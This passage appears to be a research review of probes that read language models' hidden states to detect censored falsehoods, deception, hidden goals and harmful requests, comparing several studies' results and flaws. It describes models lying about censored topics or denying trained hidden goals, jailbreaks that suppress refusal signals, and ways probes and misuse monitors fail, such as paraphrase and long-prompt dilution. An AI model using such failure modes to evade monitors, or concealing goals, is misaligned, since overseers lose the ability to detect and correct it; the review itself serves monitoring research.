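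Casademunt and colleagues also tested their probes on other material. The Roleplaying set contains honest and deceptive replies given in character, and TruthfulQA contains true and false answers to questions about common misconceptions. The last row covers answers to the ten development questions on censored subjects.

| Test | AUROC, Qwen3-32B | AUROC, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Roleplaying | 0.791 | 0.817 |
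| TruthfulQA | 0.606 | 0.527 |
| Development questions | 0.553 | 0.555 |

The probes do fairly well at detecting a deceptive role and hardly better than guessing at separating true from false statements. This fits their training data. It also weakens the conclusion that Casademunt and colleagues draw, that the probes' success is further evidence that censored models represent whether their statements are true. A probe that detected that would be expected to do better on TruthfulQA. (The test may be somewhat unfair, because the models didn't write those answers themselves and the probe read only the last token.)

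The development figures are hard to reconcile with the main results. On the 90 test questions, the probe for Qwen3-VL-8B flagged 68.7 percent of untruthful answers and passed 96.8 percent of truthful ones. Given a random untruthful answer and a random truthful one, the probe flags the first and passes the second with probability $0.687 \times 0.968 = 0.665$, and whenever it does, it gives the untruthful answer the higher score. Its AUROC on the test questions must therefore be at least 0.665, well above the 0.555 on the development questions. Chance could explain the difference, since there were only ten development questions and very few truthful answers from this model, but then the development figures are weak evidence about the probe.

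The AUROCs in the table are also the best figures from a large search, which makes them too high, as with Frank's best layers. Casademunt and colleagues tried ten wordings of the instruction at every layer and kept the combination that worked best on these three sets. They chose layer 47 for the larger model and layer 20 for the smaller one, with different wordings. The balanced accuracies are more reliable because the 90 test questions were not used to choose the settings, though the ten development questions came from the same pool and so favoured settings suited to it.

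The threshold itself may be miscalculated. The probes follow a method published by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code released with it. The code calculated the 1 percent threshold from individual tokens pooled across all replies, but the method called for one average score per reply. Correcting this lowered the share of deceptive replies caught from at least 96 percent to 73.2 percent. If Casademunt and colleagues reused that part of the code, correcting it would also change their balanced accuracies, in a direction that is hard to predict, but not their AUROCs.

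### Labels that reward completeness

A vague answer that mentions few facts and contradicts none still counts as untruthful if its honesty score is low. The prompt for the model's own verdict fits this definition because it covers evasion and bias as well as accuracy, but the probe's training instructions mention only accurate and inaccurate information. This mismatch may explain part of the gap on Qwen3-32B.

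Leaving out the ambiguous answers makes the task easier for every method. It excludes an answer with nine correct facts and one false one, which is the kind a reader would most want a detector to catch. Casademunt and colleagues also tried a stricter definition and a looser one that kept all answers and split them by honesty score alone. They report that neither changed the overall pattern.

They take GPT-4.1 mini's high accuracy as a sign that their labels are sound. But GPT-4.1 mini also supplied the reference facts, so any of its factual errors that Gemini's check missed would appear in both the labels and its verdicts. Human labels for a few hundred answers would show how much this matters. Such errors probably don't invalidate the comparison between the probe and Qwen3's own verdict, since both are scored against the same labels.

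### Falsehoods of a kind the probe hasn't seen

Censorship differs considerably from the instructed deception the probe was trained on, and other studies suggest how much accuracy a probe can lose from such a change. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained detectors on four open models instructed to lie about simple statements. With the most data and full access to hidden states, the detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on lies of that kind and 0.67 on other kinds.

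One of the other kinds resembles censorship. The model's replies under neutral conditions show that it has the answer, but it gives a different one when the question seems harmful. Here the detectors fell to 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. They did slightly better when they used only the text and a summary of the output probabilities, without hidden states. Goyal and colleagues suggest that hidden states let a detector overfit to the lies it was trained on.

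Cooney and colleagues found a similar drop when they moved from models instructed to lie to models they had trained to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender. The median balanced accuracy of three detectors fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. Censored models are closer to the second group, because their behaviour also comes from training. Given this drop, 71.3 and 82.7 percent are surprisingly good results for such a simple probe. On political falsehoods, another deception probe failed on Qwen2.5-72B, but *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports success with a much larger training set.

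### When the answer is lost at the last step

Even a probe that works may reveal nothing that couldn't be read from the model's outputs. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show that a probe can easily seem to find hidden knowledge when the outputs have just been read poorly. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems. Each listed premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as an added "not".

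The model answered YES 1,200 times and was right exactly half the time. A linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, on forms of argument that weren't in the probe's training data. The hidden states may therefore encode the right answer even when the model doesn't give it.

But the model's choice between the two words depends on a single number, the difference between their scores:

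$$m = h\cdot u_{\text{YES}} - h\cdot u_{\text{NO}}$$

The model answers YES if its margin $m$ is above zero. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 7, and two invalid ones have margins of 2 and 4. The model answers YES to all four, yet any threshold between 4 and 5 would separate the valid conclusions from the invalid ones. Something close to this happened in Qwen3-0.6B. Every margin was positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Ranking the problems by margin, without a probe, gave an AUROC of 0.887.

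Villuri and colleagues then fitted one number, a new threshold, which raised accuracy from 50.0 to 81.0 percent on forms of argument left out of the fitting. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well, but it requires knowing that half of the conclusions are valid.

They distinguish three explanations for uninformative answers. Telling them apart takes two measurements, one of the output scores and one of the hidden states.

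| Explanation | Ranking by output scores | Ranking by a probe | What would recover the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated readout | Good | Good | A better threshold |
| Concealed knowledge | Near chance | Good | Access to hidden states |
| No detectable knowledge | Poor | Poor | Nothing tested |

"Concealed" here means that the hidden states contain the information but the final calculation doesn't use it, like the first number in the earlier toy model. It doesn't imply any intention. Qwen3-0.6B is mostly a case of miscalibration, with some concealment, since the probe's AUROC is still 0.076 higher than the margin's.

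In larger models this advantage nearly disappears.

| Measurement | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8-billion-parameter model's written answers are worse than the 4-billion-parameter model's because 113 of the 1,200 contained neither YES nor NO. The margin avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

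The threshold account also held up when Villuri and colleagues varied the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and order of options, accuracy fell consistently as the margins lay farther from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The ranking of the problems changed much less. Showing Qwen3-0.6B four worked examples moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to 81.4 percent. The examples mostly shifted the margins and had little effect on which conclusions the model favoured.

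In some cases, no threshold could correct the errors. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer with an arbitrary letter instead of YES or NO, its AUROC fell as low as 0.03, so its ranking was almost perfectly backwards. Its scores still separated true answers from false ones, but with the letters the wrong way round.

A second task tested whether the method would detect knowledge that the model did not have. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the model must say whether a given final position is correct. True and false positions look alike, so the position alone does not show whether it is correct. On longer paths, Qwen3-0.6B's margin reached an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe reached 0.581. On paths of two or three steps, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The probe's largest advantage in the study therefore came on short paths, where the model had only partly worked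 out the answer.

The problems were artificial and in English, the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and no developer had trained the models to withhold the answers. The size of the gap could be quite different for censorship.

### Reading the outputs of a censored model

Casademunt and colleagues recorded only each model's yes-or-no verdicts, but the scores behind them would give a fairer comparison with the probe. Qwen3-VL-8B wrongly rejected 29.0 percent of truthful answers that the prompt attributed to another model. A shifted threshold might explain this, as with Qwen3-0.6B's constant YES. If correcting the threshold made the model's verdicts much more accurate than the probe's, there would be little reason to read the hidden states except to save compute.

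A shifted threshold can't explain the failure when the user asks directly. The model admitted fault in 51.6 percent of truthful answers and denied it in 79.5 percent of untruthful ones. If we pair each truthful answer with each untruthful one, the model admitted fault in the truthful answer and denied it in the untruthful one in about 41 percent of pairs ($0.516 \times 0.795$). If a single score determines these replies, it ranks all those pairs wrongly whatever the threshold, so its AUROC can't exceed 0.59. This calculation is rough because the model replies in free text and there are so few truthful answers. But it suggests that the direct question produces either concealment or a different computation altogether. Fitting a probe to the model's hidden states as it answers that question would help to tell which.

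Probes should also be compared with simple measures of the visible text. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions instead of judging supplied ones, ten simple features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. Under a strict definition of correctness, the features reached an AUROC of 0.947 for the 4-billion-parameter model, and the probe reached 0.818. The models tended to fail by writing fragments, which a reader can see without examining the model's internals.

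The answers in Casademunt and colleagues' study are also free text, and their labels depend partly on how many facts an answer mentions. A short stock reply will usually mention few, so a classifier that used only length and a few official phrases might do very well on this test. Neither the probe's results nor the model's own verdicts show much unless they are more accurate than such a classifier.

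Goyal and colleagues did include a text-only detector, and adding hidden states improved it considerably. For lies of the kind used in training, the hidden state nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. But the text detector used word counts, a much weaker method than asking a language model for a verdict. Its AUROC also ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma, so the benefit of a probe depends on how easily a model's lies can be detected from their wording.

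None of these comparisons directly distinguishes a fact that a model withholds from one it never learned. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts a forensic test to do this. The model is given a question with several candidate answers, and the method uses its hidden states to identify which one it recognises as correct. Across eight models, this identified the answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 for facts the models had not learned. Recognition stayed high when a model withheld an answer it had learned, and fell to the level of an unlearned fact after training had removed the knowledge. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the candidates could be four possible names for Liu Xiaobo's wife. If the test showed that the model recognised Liu Xia's name while writing that the authorities had respected her rights, a general ability to guess what happens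 to dissidents' families could not explain that recognition.

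## A failed deception probe on Qwen2.5-72B and a larger later study

Casademunt and colleagues' falsehood probe worked moderately well on two Qwen3 models, but a similar probe failed on Qwen2.5-72B, an earlier Alibaba model. Zhuang, Reinthal and Fornasiere (2026) describe this result from a hackathon project in *Deception Detection in Chinese LLMs*.

They first checked that the model behaves differently on censored subjects. They asked it 50 sensitive questions and 50 control questions, five times each, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini grade the answers. Evasiveness averaged 28.0 out of 100 on the sensitive questions and 7.2 on the controls. Faulty reasoning, such as propaganda claims or whataboutism, appeared in 37.2 percent of the sensitive answers and 3.2 percent of the control answers. When asked what is happening to the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, the model wrote about social stability, education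 and jobs, and left out the detention camps.

Zhuang and colleagues trained one probe for Qwen2.5-72B and another for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, using data from pairs of prompts that tell a model to be honest or deceptive. Both probes read layer 22 of 80. The table gives the AUROC on each test.

| Test | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest or deceptive replies in a role-play | 0.703 | 0.786 |
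| Sensitive or control questions | 0.454 | 0.714 |

With 50 questions of each kind, the standard error of the 0.454 is about 0.06, so a result this far below 0.5 is consistent with guessing. Llama's 0.714 is clearly above chance.

### Why Llama's 0.714 is not a success

The AUROC of 0.714 on Llama probably reflects false alarms, although the figures seem to show that the method works on Llama and fails on Qwen. Llama isn't a Chinese model and presumably answers most of these questions truthfully. A probe that detected only deception should therefore score its answers to both sets of questions about equally, which would give an AUROC near 0.5. Zhuang and colleagues note that some of the sensitive questions mention genocide or torture, and the probe may be reacting to that.

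Probes of this type are known to raise false alarms. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 2 play a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. They suggest the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, it could also miss a censored answer, because a censored model is expected to give the official account.

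Zhuang and colleagues' full set of 1,058 questions includes 278 control questions on the same political themes in other countries and 40 on Chinese culture or uncontroversial Chinese people. Frank's topic probes needed controls like these 40. But the published probe scores pool all 50 controls, so they don't show whether Llama's probe responds to China, to politics or to violence.

### The highest score the test allowed

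The labels in this test mark the topic of each question, not whether the answer is deceptive. This limits how well even a perfect probe could do. Let $p$ be the share of sensitive answers that are deceptive, $q$ the share of control answers that are, and $a$ the probe's AUROC at separating deceptive answers from the rest. If the topic itself doesn't affect the probe, its expected score on the test is

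$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(p - q)$$

This is because the probe can beat chance only on pairs in which exactly one answer is deceptive. Its score rises when that answer is to the sensitive question and falls when it is to the control.

The rates of faulty reasoning, 0.372 and 0.032, are rough estimates of $p$ and $q$. A perfect probe ($a = 1$) would then score 0.67. A probe that did as well on censored answers as this one did on role-play ($a = 0.703$) would score 0.57.

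The observed 0.454 is almost four standard errors below 0.67, so the labels alone can't explain the failure. But it is only about two standard errors below 0.57. A mediocre probe and unsuitable labels together would explain most of the result, whatever Qwen represents about its own answers.

### What the other explanations predict

Several other explanations could contribute, and each predicts something that researchers could check.

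| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The probe is weak in general | A better probe improves on role-play and on censored answers |
| Layer 22 is a poor choice for Qwen | The same method works at another layer |
| Averaging over tokens hides a brief signal | Single tokens score high where the answer misleads |
| The labels mark topics | The score rises once the labels describe each answer |
| The answers mostly omit facts | The probe flags flat denials but not evasive answers |
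| The probe learned another kind of deception | Different training prompts work on the same answers |
| The model doesn't represent its answer as deceptive | Probes for deceptive intent fail at every layer, even on flat denials |

The probe was probably weak. It reached an AUROC of 0.786 on role-play, whereas the original probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose method it copied, reached 0.96 with Llama-3.3-70B. It came within 0.04 of the original on two tests in which a model conceals insider trading, so it can detect some kinds of deception well.

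Zhuang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to their use of one layer, whereas they say the original combined about 40. The evidence on layers is mixed. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters as the models argued for right or wrong answers. The probes' accuracy was close to chance in early layers and peaked about two-thirds of the way through. Layer 22 of 80 is 28 percent of the way through, so it may be too early for Qwen. However, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 and found that the choice among three layers explained only 2.7 percent of the variation in performance, but they didn't test combining layers.

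The best layer can also depend on the kind of lie. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes at two depths in the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small. When the model lied about itself, for example by claiming to be human, AUROC rose from 0.76 at 20 percent of the way through the layers to 0.84 at 66 percent. For wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions, AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.31 between the same two depths.

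Averaging is a less likely culprit. Zhuang and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the answer's $n$ tokens and scored the result, while the original method scored each token and then averaged. For a weighted sum, the order makes no difference:

$$w\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\Big) + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w\cdot h_i + b\right)$$

The two can differ only if the probe turns each token's score into a probability before averaging, or if averaging during training changes the weights. A long answer can still dilute a short signal. If five tokens out of 100 score 4 and the others score 0, the average is only 0.2. But in Natarajan and colleagues' experiments, the choice of tokens explained less than 1 percent of the variation in both Gemma 2 and Llama-3.3-70B.

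### Omissions, reflexes and several kinds of deception

The Xinjiang answer misleads mainly by leaving out the camps. Much of what it asserts could be true, such as the claim that the government has provided schools and jobs, so a probe for false statements might be correct not to flag those parts.

Training on omissions might help, but probably not in every case. Moustafa and colleagues trained separate probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. At the deeper layer, the probe trained on omissions did best on both tests with hazardous subjects, including one where the model denied having dangerous knowledge. It did not do best on the other two tests. A probe trained on all three kinds together never did best, though each probe had only about 1,000 of these examples.

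Even a flat denial may not be represented as deception inside the model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish strategic deception, which aims to change what someone believes, from a conditioned response such as an opossum playing dead. Their language-model example of a conditioned response is a model that has learned to give wrong answers to users named Alice. Censorship could work the same way, with a mention of Xinjiang directly triggering the official account.

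One failed probe can't establish this, because models seem to represent deception in more than one way. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes with different prompts, each naming a different kind of deception. The wording of the prompts explained about 71 percent of the variation in performance in both models. On a test containing lies about facts the model knew, probes trained with the standard prompts had an AUROC of 0.374, while those trained with prompts about lying under pressure had an AUROC of 0.697. Not all of the 16 kinds were distinct, though, as their scores fell into four groups. Probes for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, among others, scored answers very similarly.

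Boxo and colleagues counted directions by fitting a probe, removing its direction from the hidden states, fitting another probe to what remained, and repeating this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and nearly 100 in the 14-billion-parameter version. A single distinction can leave redundant traces in many directions, so 100 directions don't imply 100 kinds of deception. But a probe that uses only one direction may not work on answers where others matter more.

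An AUROC far below 0.5 can even show that the information is present. When Mistral Small denied having hazardous knowledge, Moustafa and colleagues' standard probe scored 0.13 at the deeper layer, so it ranked most pairs of answers backwards. A new probe fitted to half of that test's data, after a follow-up question, scored 0.95 on the other half. Fitting such a probe to Qwen2.5-72B's censored answers would show whether any linear direction separates deceptive answers from truthful ones, but nobody has reported doing this.

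### What counts as a knowing falsehood

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid some of these problems by giving up on deceptive intent. They look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false. Suppose a model $M$ gives a reply $r$ after a context $C$, which includes any written reasoning. The reply contains a knowing falsehood if

$$\text{for at least one statement } s \text{ asserted in } r:\quad \text{Bel}_M(\neg s \mid C)$$

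where $\text{Bel}_M(\neg s \mid C)$ means that the model believes, in that context, that $s$ is false. Omissions and misleading truths don't count. A true statement does count if the model believes it to be false.

The definition is only useful with a test for belief, and Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence:

- The context itself contains clear evidence, such as a tool result that contradicts the reply.
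- The model gives the other answer when the researchers remove a pressure or incentive to lie and change as little else as possible.
- The model's training required it to learn the fact.

A reader can check the first kind from the transcript. Checking the other two requires knowledge of the model, and Hollinsworth and colleagues call these falsehoods "introspective". Censored answers belong in this group, because a reader can't tell from the text alone whether the model has learned the correct information.

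Their training set, FIBS, consists almost entirely of falsehoods that a reader can check, so the same labels work for any competent model. It has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. About three quarters of them take a conversation from an existing dataset and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The original answer may be honest or deceptive, and the reply to the new question may be true or false. "Yes" can therefore be either true or a lie, which makes it hard for a probe to succeed by recognising a topic or a word.

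### Four probes and a follow-up question

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four types of probe on this data, all reading six layers from 30 to 90 percent of the way through the model. The simplest averages the scores of six linear probes, one per layer, each reading only the last token. The second replaces each linear probe with a small neural network. The other two read every token of the final exchange and combine the layers. The covariance probe uses the average of the hidden states and how their values vary together, while the axial probe is a small transformer. For the largest Qwen3.5 model, the six linear probes have 24,582 parameters in total, and the axial probe has about 7.3 million.

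To test an answer, they append the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in the model's reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The final score is the difference:

$$\text{contrast} = f(\text{transcript with "Yes"}) - f(\text{transcript with "No"})$$

If a mention of torture raises both scores equally, it cancels out. This addresses the problem that probably produced Llama's 0.714.

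For comparison, they measured the model's preference between the two replies as the log-probability of "No" minus that of "Yes" after the same question. They call this the model's self-report. Like Villuri and colleagues' margin, it doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it a fairer comparison than a written verdict.

### The censorship test

The test put 90 of Casademunt and colleagues' questions to five Qwen3.5 models, with 2 to 397 billion parameters, and to Kimi K3, a much larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The paper's abstract describes the models as lying "when put under pressure", but the sample transcripts contain only a plain question, such as why Hong Kong's 2019 district council elections mattered politically. The pressure therefore seems to come from what the models learned in training.

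Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each answer from 0 (truthful) to 100 (deceptive). Hollinsworth and colleagues dropped refusals, counted answers above 90 as deceptive and those below 10 as honest, and left out the rest. They kept sampling until they had at least 100 answers of each kind per model.

The first column below covers results for Kimi K3 and the four Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters. For the second column, Hollinsworth and colleagues used only each probe's score for "Yes" and set its threshold to flag 5 percent of honest FIBS transcripts.

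| Detector | Tokens read | AUROC | Kimi K3's deceptive answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | last | at least 0.98 | 17% |
| Small neural networks | last | at least 0.98 | 43% |
| Covariance probe | final exchange | at least 0.98 | 100% |
| Axial probe | final exchange | at least 0.98 | 100% |

The model's self-report scored 0.70 to 0.96 across the five Qwen3.5 models and 1.00 on Kimi K3. The probes therefore add information beyond the self-report on the larger Qwen models, while Kimi K3's output probabilities already separate the two groups perfectly. On the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the four probes scored only 0.61 to 0.80.

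The last column shows that a probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most deceptive answers. Kimi K3's linear probes rank the answers almost perfectly but miss 83 percent of the deceptive ones, because the threshold from FIBS doesn't suit these answers. A related problem appears in *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of AI agents under pressure, where the falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9 percent of the deceptive runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. When so few false alarms are allowed, a few high-scoring honest cases are enough to force the threshold up.

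### What the selection left out

This test was much easier than Zhuang and colleagues' because its rule for choosing answers discarded 81 to 92 percent of each model's answers. A score above 90 requires a categorical denial of well-documented events or an aggressive insistence on the government's view. Qwen2.5-72B's answer about Xinjiang, which ignores the camps, would probably have scored in the middle range and been discarded. Even the example of a deceptive answer that Hollinsworth and colleagues print has a score of 85, too low for their own rule.

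The test also doesn't check whether each answer meets their definition of a knowing falsehood. The judge compares answers with independent sources, and nobody checked whether the model believed something other than what it said. Truthful answers to the same question would be decent evidence that the model knew the facts, but each model gave honest answers to only 2 to 22 of the 90 questions, so for most questions there is no honest answer to compare with the false ones.

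This also means that the deceptive and honest groups differ in subject. The contrast score should reduce the effect of subject matter but may not remove it. Comparing only deceptive and honest answers to the same question would settle whether the probe separates them when the subject is the same. In the published example, the axial probe scored the deceptive answer about the Hong Kong elections higher than the truthful one (−4.84 against −15.93), which is encouraging, but this is a single pair.

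Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that the probes can detect belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of a Qwen3.6 model, each trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. The same denial can be a lie or the truth, depending on which goal the version has. The axial probe separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC of 0.90 or more in five of the eight versions.

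It did worst, with an AUROC of 0.63, on a model trained to give wrong answers to mathematics questions in English. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when an example of this behaviour came earlier in the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that without the example, the model may not have believed it had the goal of giving wrong answers. Censored models could show the same pattern.

### Which differences could explain the success

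The two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Zhuang and colleagues | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3.5 (2 to 397 billion parameters), Kimi K3 |
| Training data | Honest and deceptive prompt pairs | 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds |
| Layers | One, 28% of the way through | Six, from 30% to 90% |
| Text scored | The answer | The answer and a follow-up question |
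| Labels | Topic of the question | Rating of each answer |
| Answers used | All | The clearest 8 to 19% |

The linear probes read one token and also reached an AUROC of 0.98, so neither reading many tokens nor using a more complex architecture can be essential to the high AUROCs. But the more complex architectures helped a great deal at a fixed threshold on Kimi K3.

On the larger Qwen3.5 models, every probe did better with the follow-up question and the contrast score. But a follow-up question isn't enough by itself. Moustafa and colleagues also tried one, with a single filled-in "No" and a much smaller training set, and their probe's AUROC was at most 0.58 on all four tests in both models. Either the contrast or the larger training set could account for the difference. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes kept improving with more data, up to the full set, but they measured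 this on agents carrying out hidden side tasks, not on censored answers.

No experiment has yet changed only the labels, only the training data or only the model. The easiest first step would be to rate the answers Zhuang and colleagues already have for truthfulness and recompute the old probe's AUROC, which would show how much of the failure came from labelling by topic. Running a FIBS-trained probe on the same answers would then test whether the original probe was at fault. If the new probe flagged Qwen2.5-72B's flat denials but not answers like the one about Xinjiang, the original probe was too weak, and omission remains a problem even for a good probe. If it missed the denials too, the cause would more likely be how Qwen2.5-72B represents its censored answers.

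## Probes for harmful requests and their limits

Chat models refuse many harmful requests as well as censored political questions, so probes for harm are a useful comparison. They are also easier to study, because companies have already tested them on real traffic and researchers can use the same labels for every model, since whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on the model.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

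A probe that separates refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones could be detecting either the harm or the model's upcoming refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

The chat format marks the end of the user's turn with a few fixed tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that models refused far fewer harmful requests without these tokens, which suggests that refusal partly forms at those tokens. They therefore compared hidden states at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole input, after the closing marker.

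Researchers measured whether each hidden state was closer to the cluster of refused harmful requests or to the cluster of answered harmless ones. The informative cases are the model's mistakes, in which it answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

| Request | Closer cluster at the request's last token | Closer cluster at the input's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
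| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

The model's internal states group by harmfulness at the end of the request and by the model's response at the end of the full input. The researchers acknowledge that the later grouping could also arise because the model may have changed its assessment of the harm and responded accordingly.

To test this, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the input, each as a difference between cluster averages. Adding either direction to the hidden states of harmless requests made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse them. To tell the two directions apart, they added a question to each request, "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. They give these examples.

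| Request | Unaltered answer | After changing harmfulness | After adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The bomb example is the best evidence that the refusal direction doesn't represent harm. With that direction added, the model answered that a request to make a bomb could not cause harm. A direction that represented harm should have reinforced "Certainly", the answer that it could. Adding the harmfulness direction to an ordinary request makes the model refuse, so that direction does more than push the model towards "Certainly".

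It is less clear that the refusal direction represents a decision to decline. In reply to a reader's question, Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the "refusal rate" in this test counts "No" answers, so the direction may only make negative words more likely. The cosine similarity between the two directions, about 0.1 in Llama 2, is also weak evidence that they represent different things. The directions come from different tokens, and a model could store the same information in a different form at each token.

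Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and the separation would explain how some of them work. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally lowered the refusal signal, while some left the harmfulness signal high. However, *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both signals before the model starts its reply. It introduces a training method that links the two directions to make models safer.

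Zhao and colleagues also built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies requests by their harmfulness cluster. Using Qwen2's hidden states, it was 75 percent accurate on jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. Further training that made models accept harmful requests left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports that a linear boundary separates harmful from harmless requests in 12 models, including base models and models modified to stop refusing. A model can therefore encode something closely related to harm without refusing, much as Qwen3.5-9B-Base encodes sensitive topics without giving the official account.

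### From 99 percent accuracy to almost none

Probes trained to detect harmful requests may be detecting their wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last-layer hidden states of seven chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each training set combined harmless instructions from Alpaca with harmful requests from one of two collections. The probes were at least 98.8 percent accurate on held-out requests from the same sources.

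On collections absent from training, the probes flagged only 0 to 30.5 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 0.4 to 43.4 percent of those in AdvBench, and wrongly flagged 4.8 to 20.8 percent of harmless requests from Dolly, another instruction dataset.

In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of the harmful requests in HarmBench than of the harmless ones in Dolly. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain this, because a probe that ranked harmful requests above harmless ones would flag a larger share of the harmful ones at any useful threshold.

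The form of the requests may explain this. The two harmful training collections consist mostly of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that learned to flag questions would do very well in training but miss most harmful instructions. Results from the first layer of three models support this explanation. Probes there were 94 to 98 percent accurate on the training sources, even though the last token's hidden state at that layer contains little information about the meaning of the whole request.

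Wang and colleagues also trained Naive Bayes classifiers, which add up evidence from single words and short phrases without using a language model. The classifiers' accuracy on text from their training sources ranged from 84 to 100 percent, mostly above 95. High accuracy on the usual test therefore doesn't require understanding harm, though this doesn't prove that the probes use the same words.

A more direct test changed the meaning of each request but kept the wording as similar as possible. GPT-4o replaced the harmful parts, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". It then paraphrased the harmless versions. The table covers AdvBench and HarmBench requests and uses probes for three models, retrained on those two collections and Alpaca.

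| Meaning | Original form | Changed form |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Nearly all flagged | Not tested |
| Harmless | 63.5 to 79.4% flagged | 0 to 17.3% flagged |

The form and vocabulary of a request strongly affected whether the probes flagged it. They flagged most of the harmless requests that kept the original form, but far fewer after paraphrasing. They also flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

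The missing condition matters, though, because if the probes still flagged harmful requests after a paraphrase, they would be responding partly to meaning. The replacements were also sometimes odd, since the instructions asked for words that sounded or looked like the originals, and the hidden states could reflect that oddness.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe, the models answered correctly 96.5 to 100 percent of the time, including on AdvBench and HarmBench. The models could therefore use information that the probes missed. The probes failed because of their own limits and those of their training data, and their failure does not prove that hidden states lack a representation of harm. The results of Zhao and colleagues' interventions are harder to explain by wording alone, because adding a direction that represented only "this is an instruction"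 should not make a model answer that baking a cake could cause harm.

### What made misuse monitors more robust

Companies that use probes as monitors face the same problem, because real requests differ from the training data and attackers change their wording on purpose. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed the monitors Google now uses in Gemini.

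Long prompts caused the most striking failure. The researchers inserted harmful requests into prompts full of computer code, in a test set where similar harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. A probe that averages its scores over all tokens gives a 100-token request about 0.01 percent of the total weight. The alternative they selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest:

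$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

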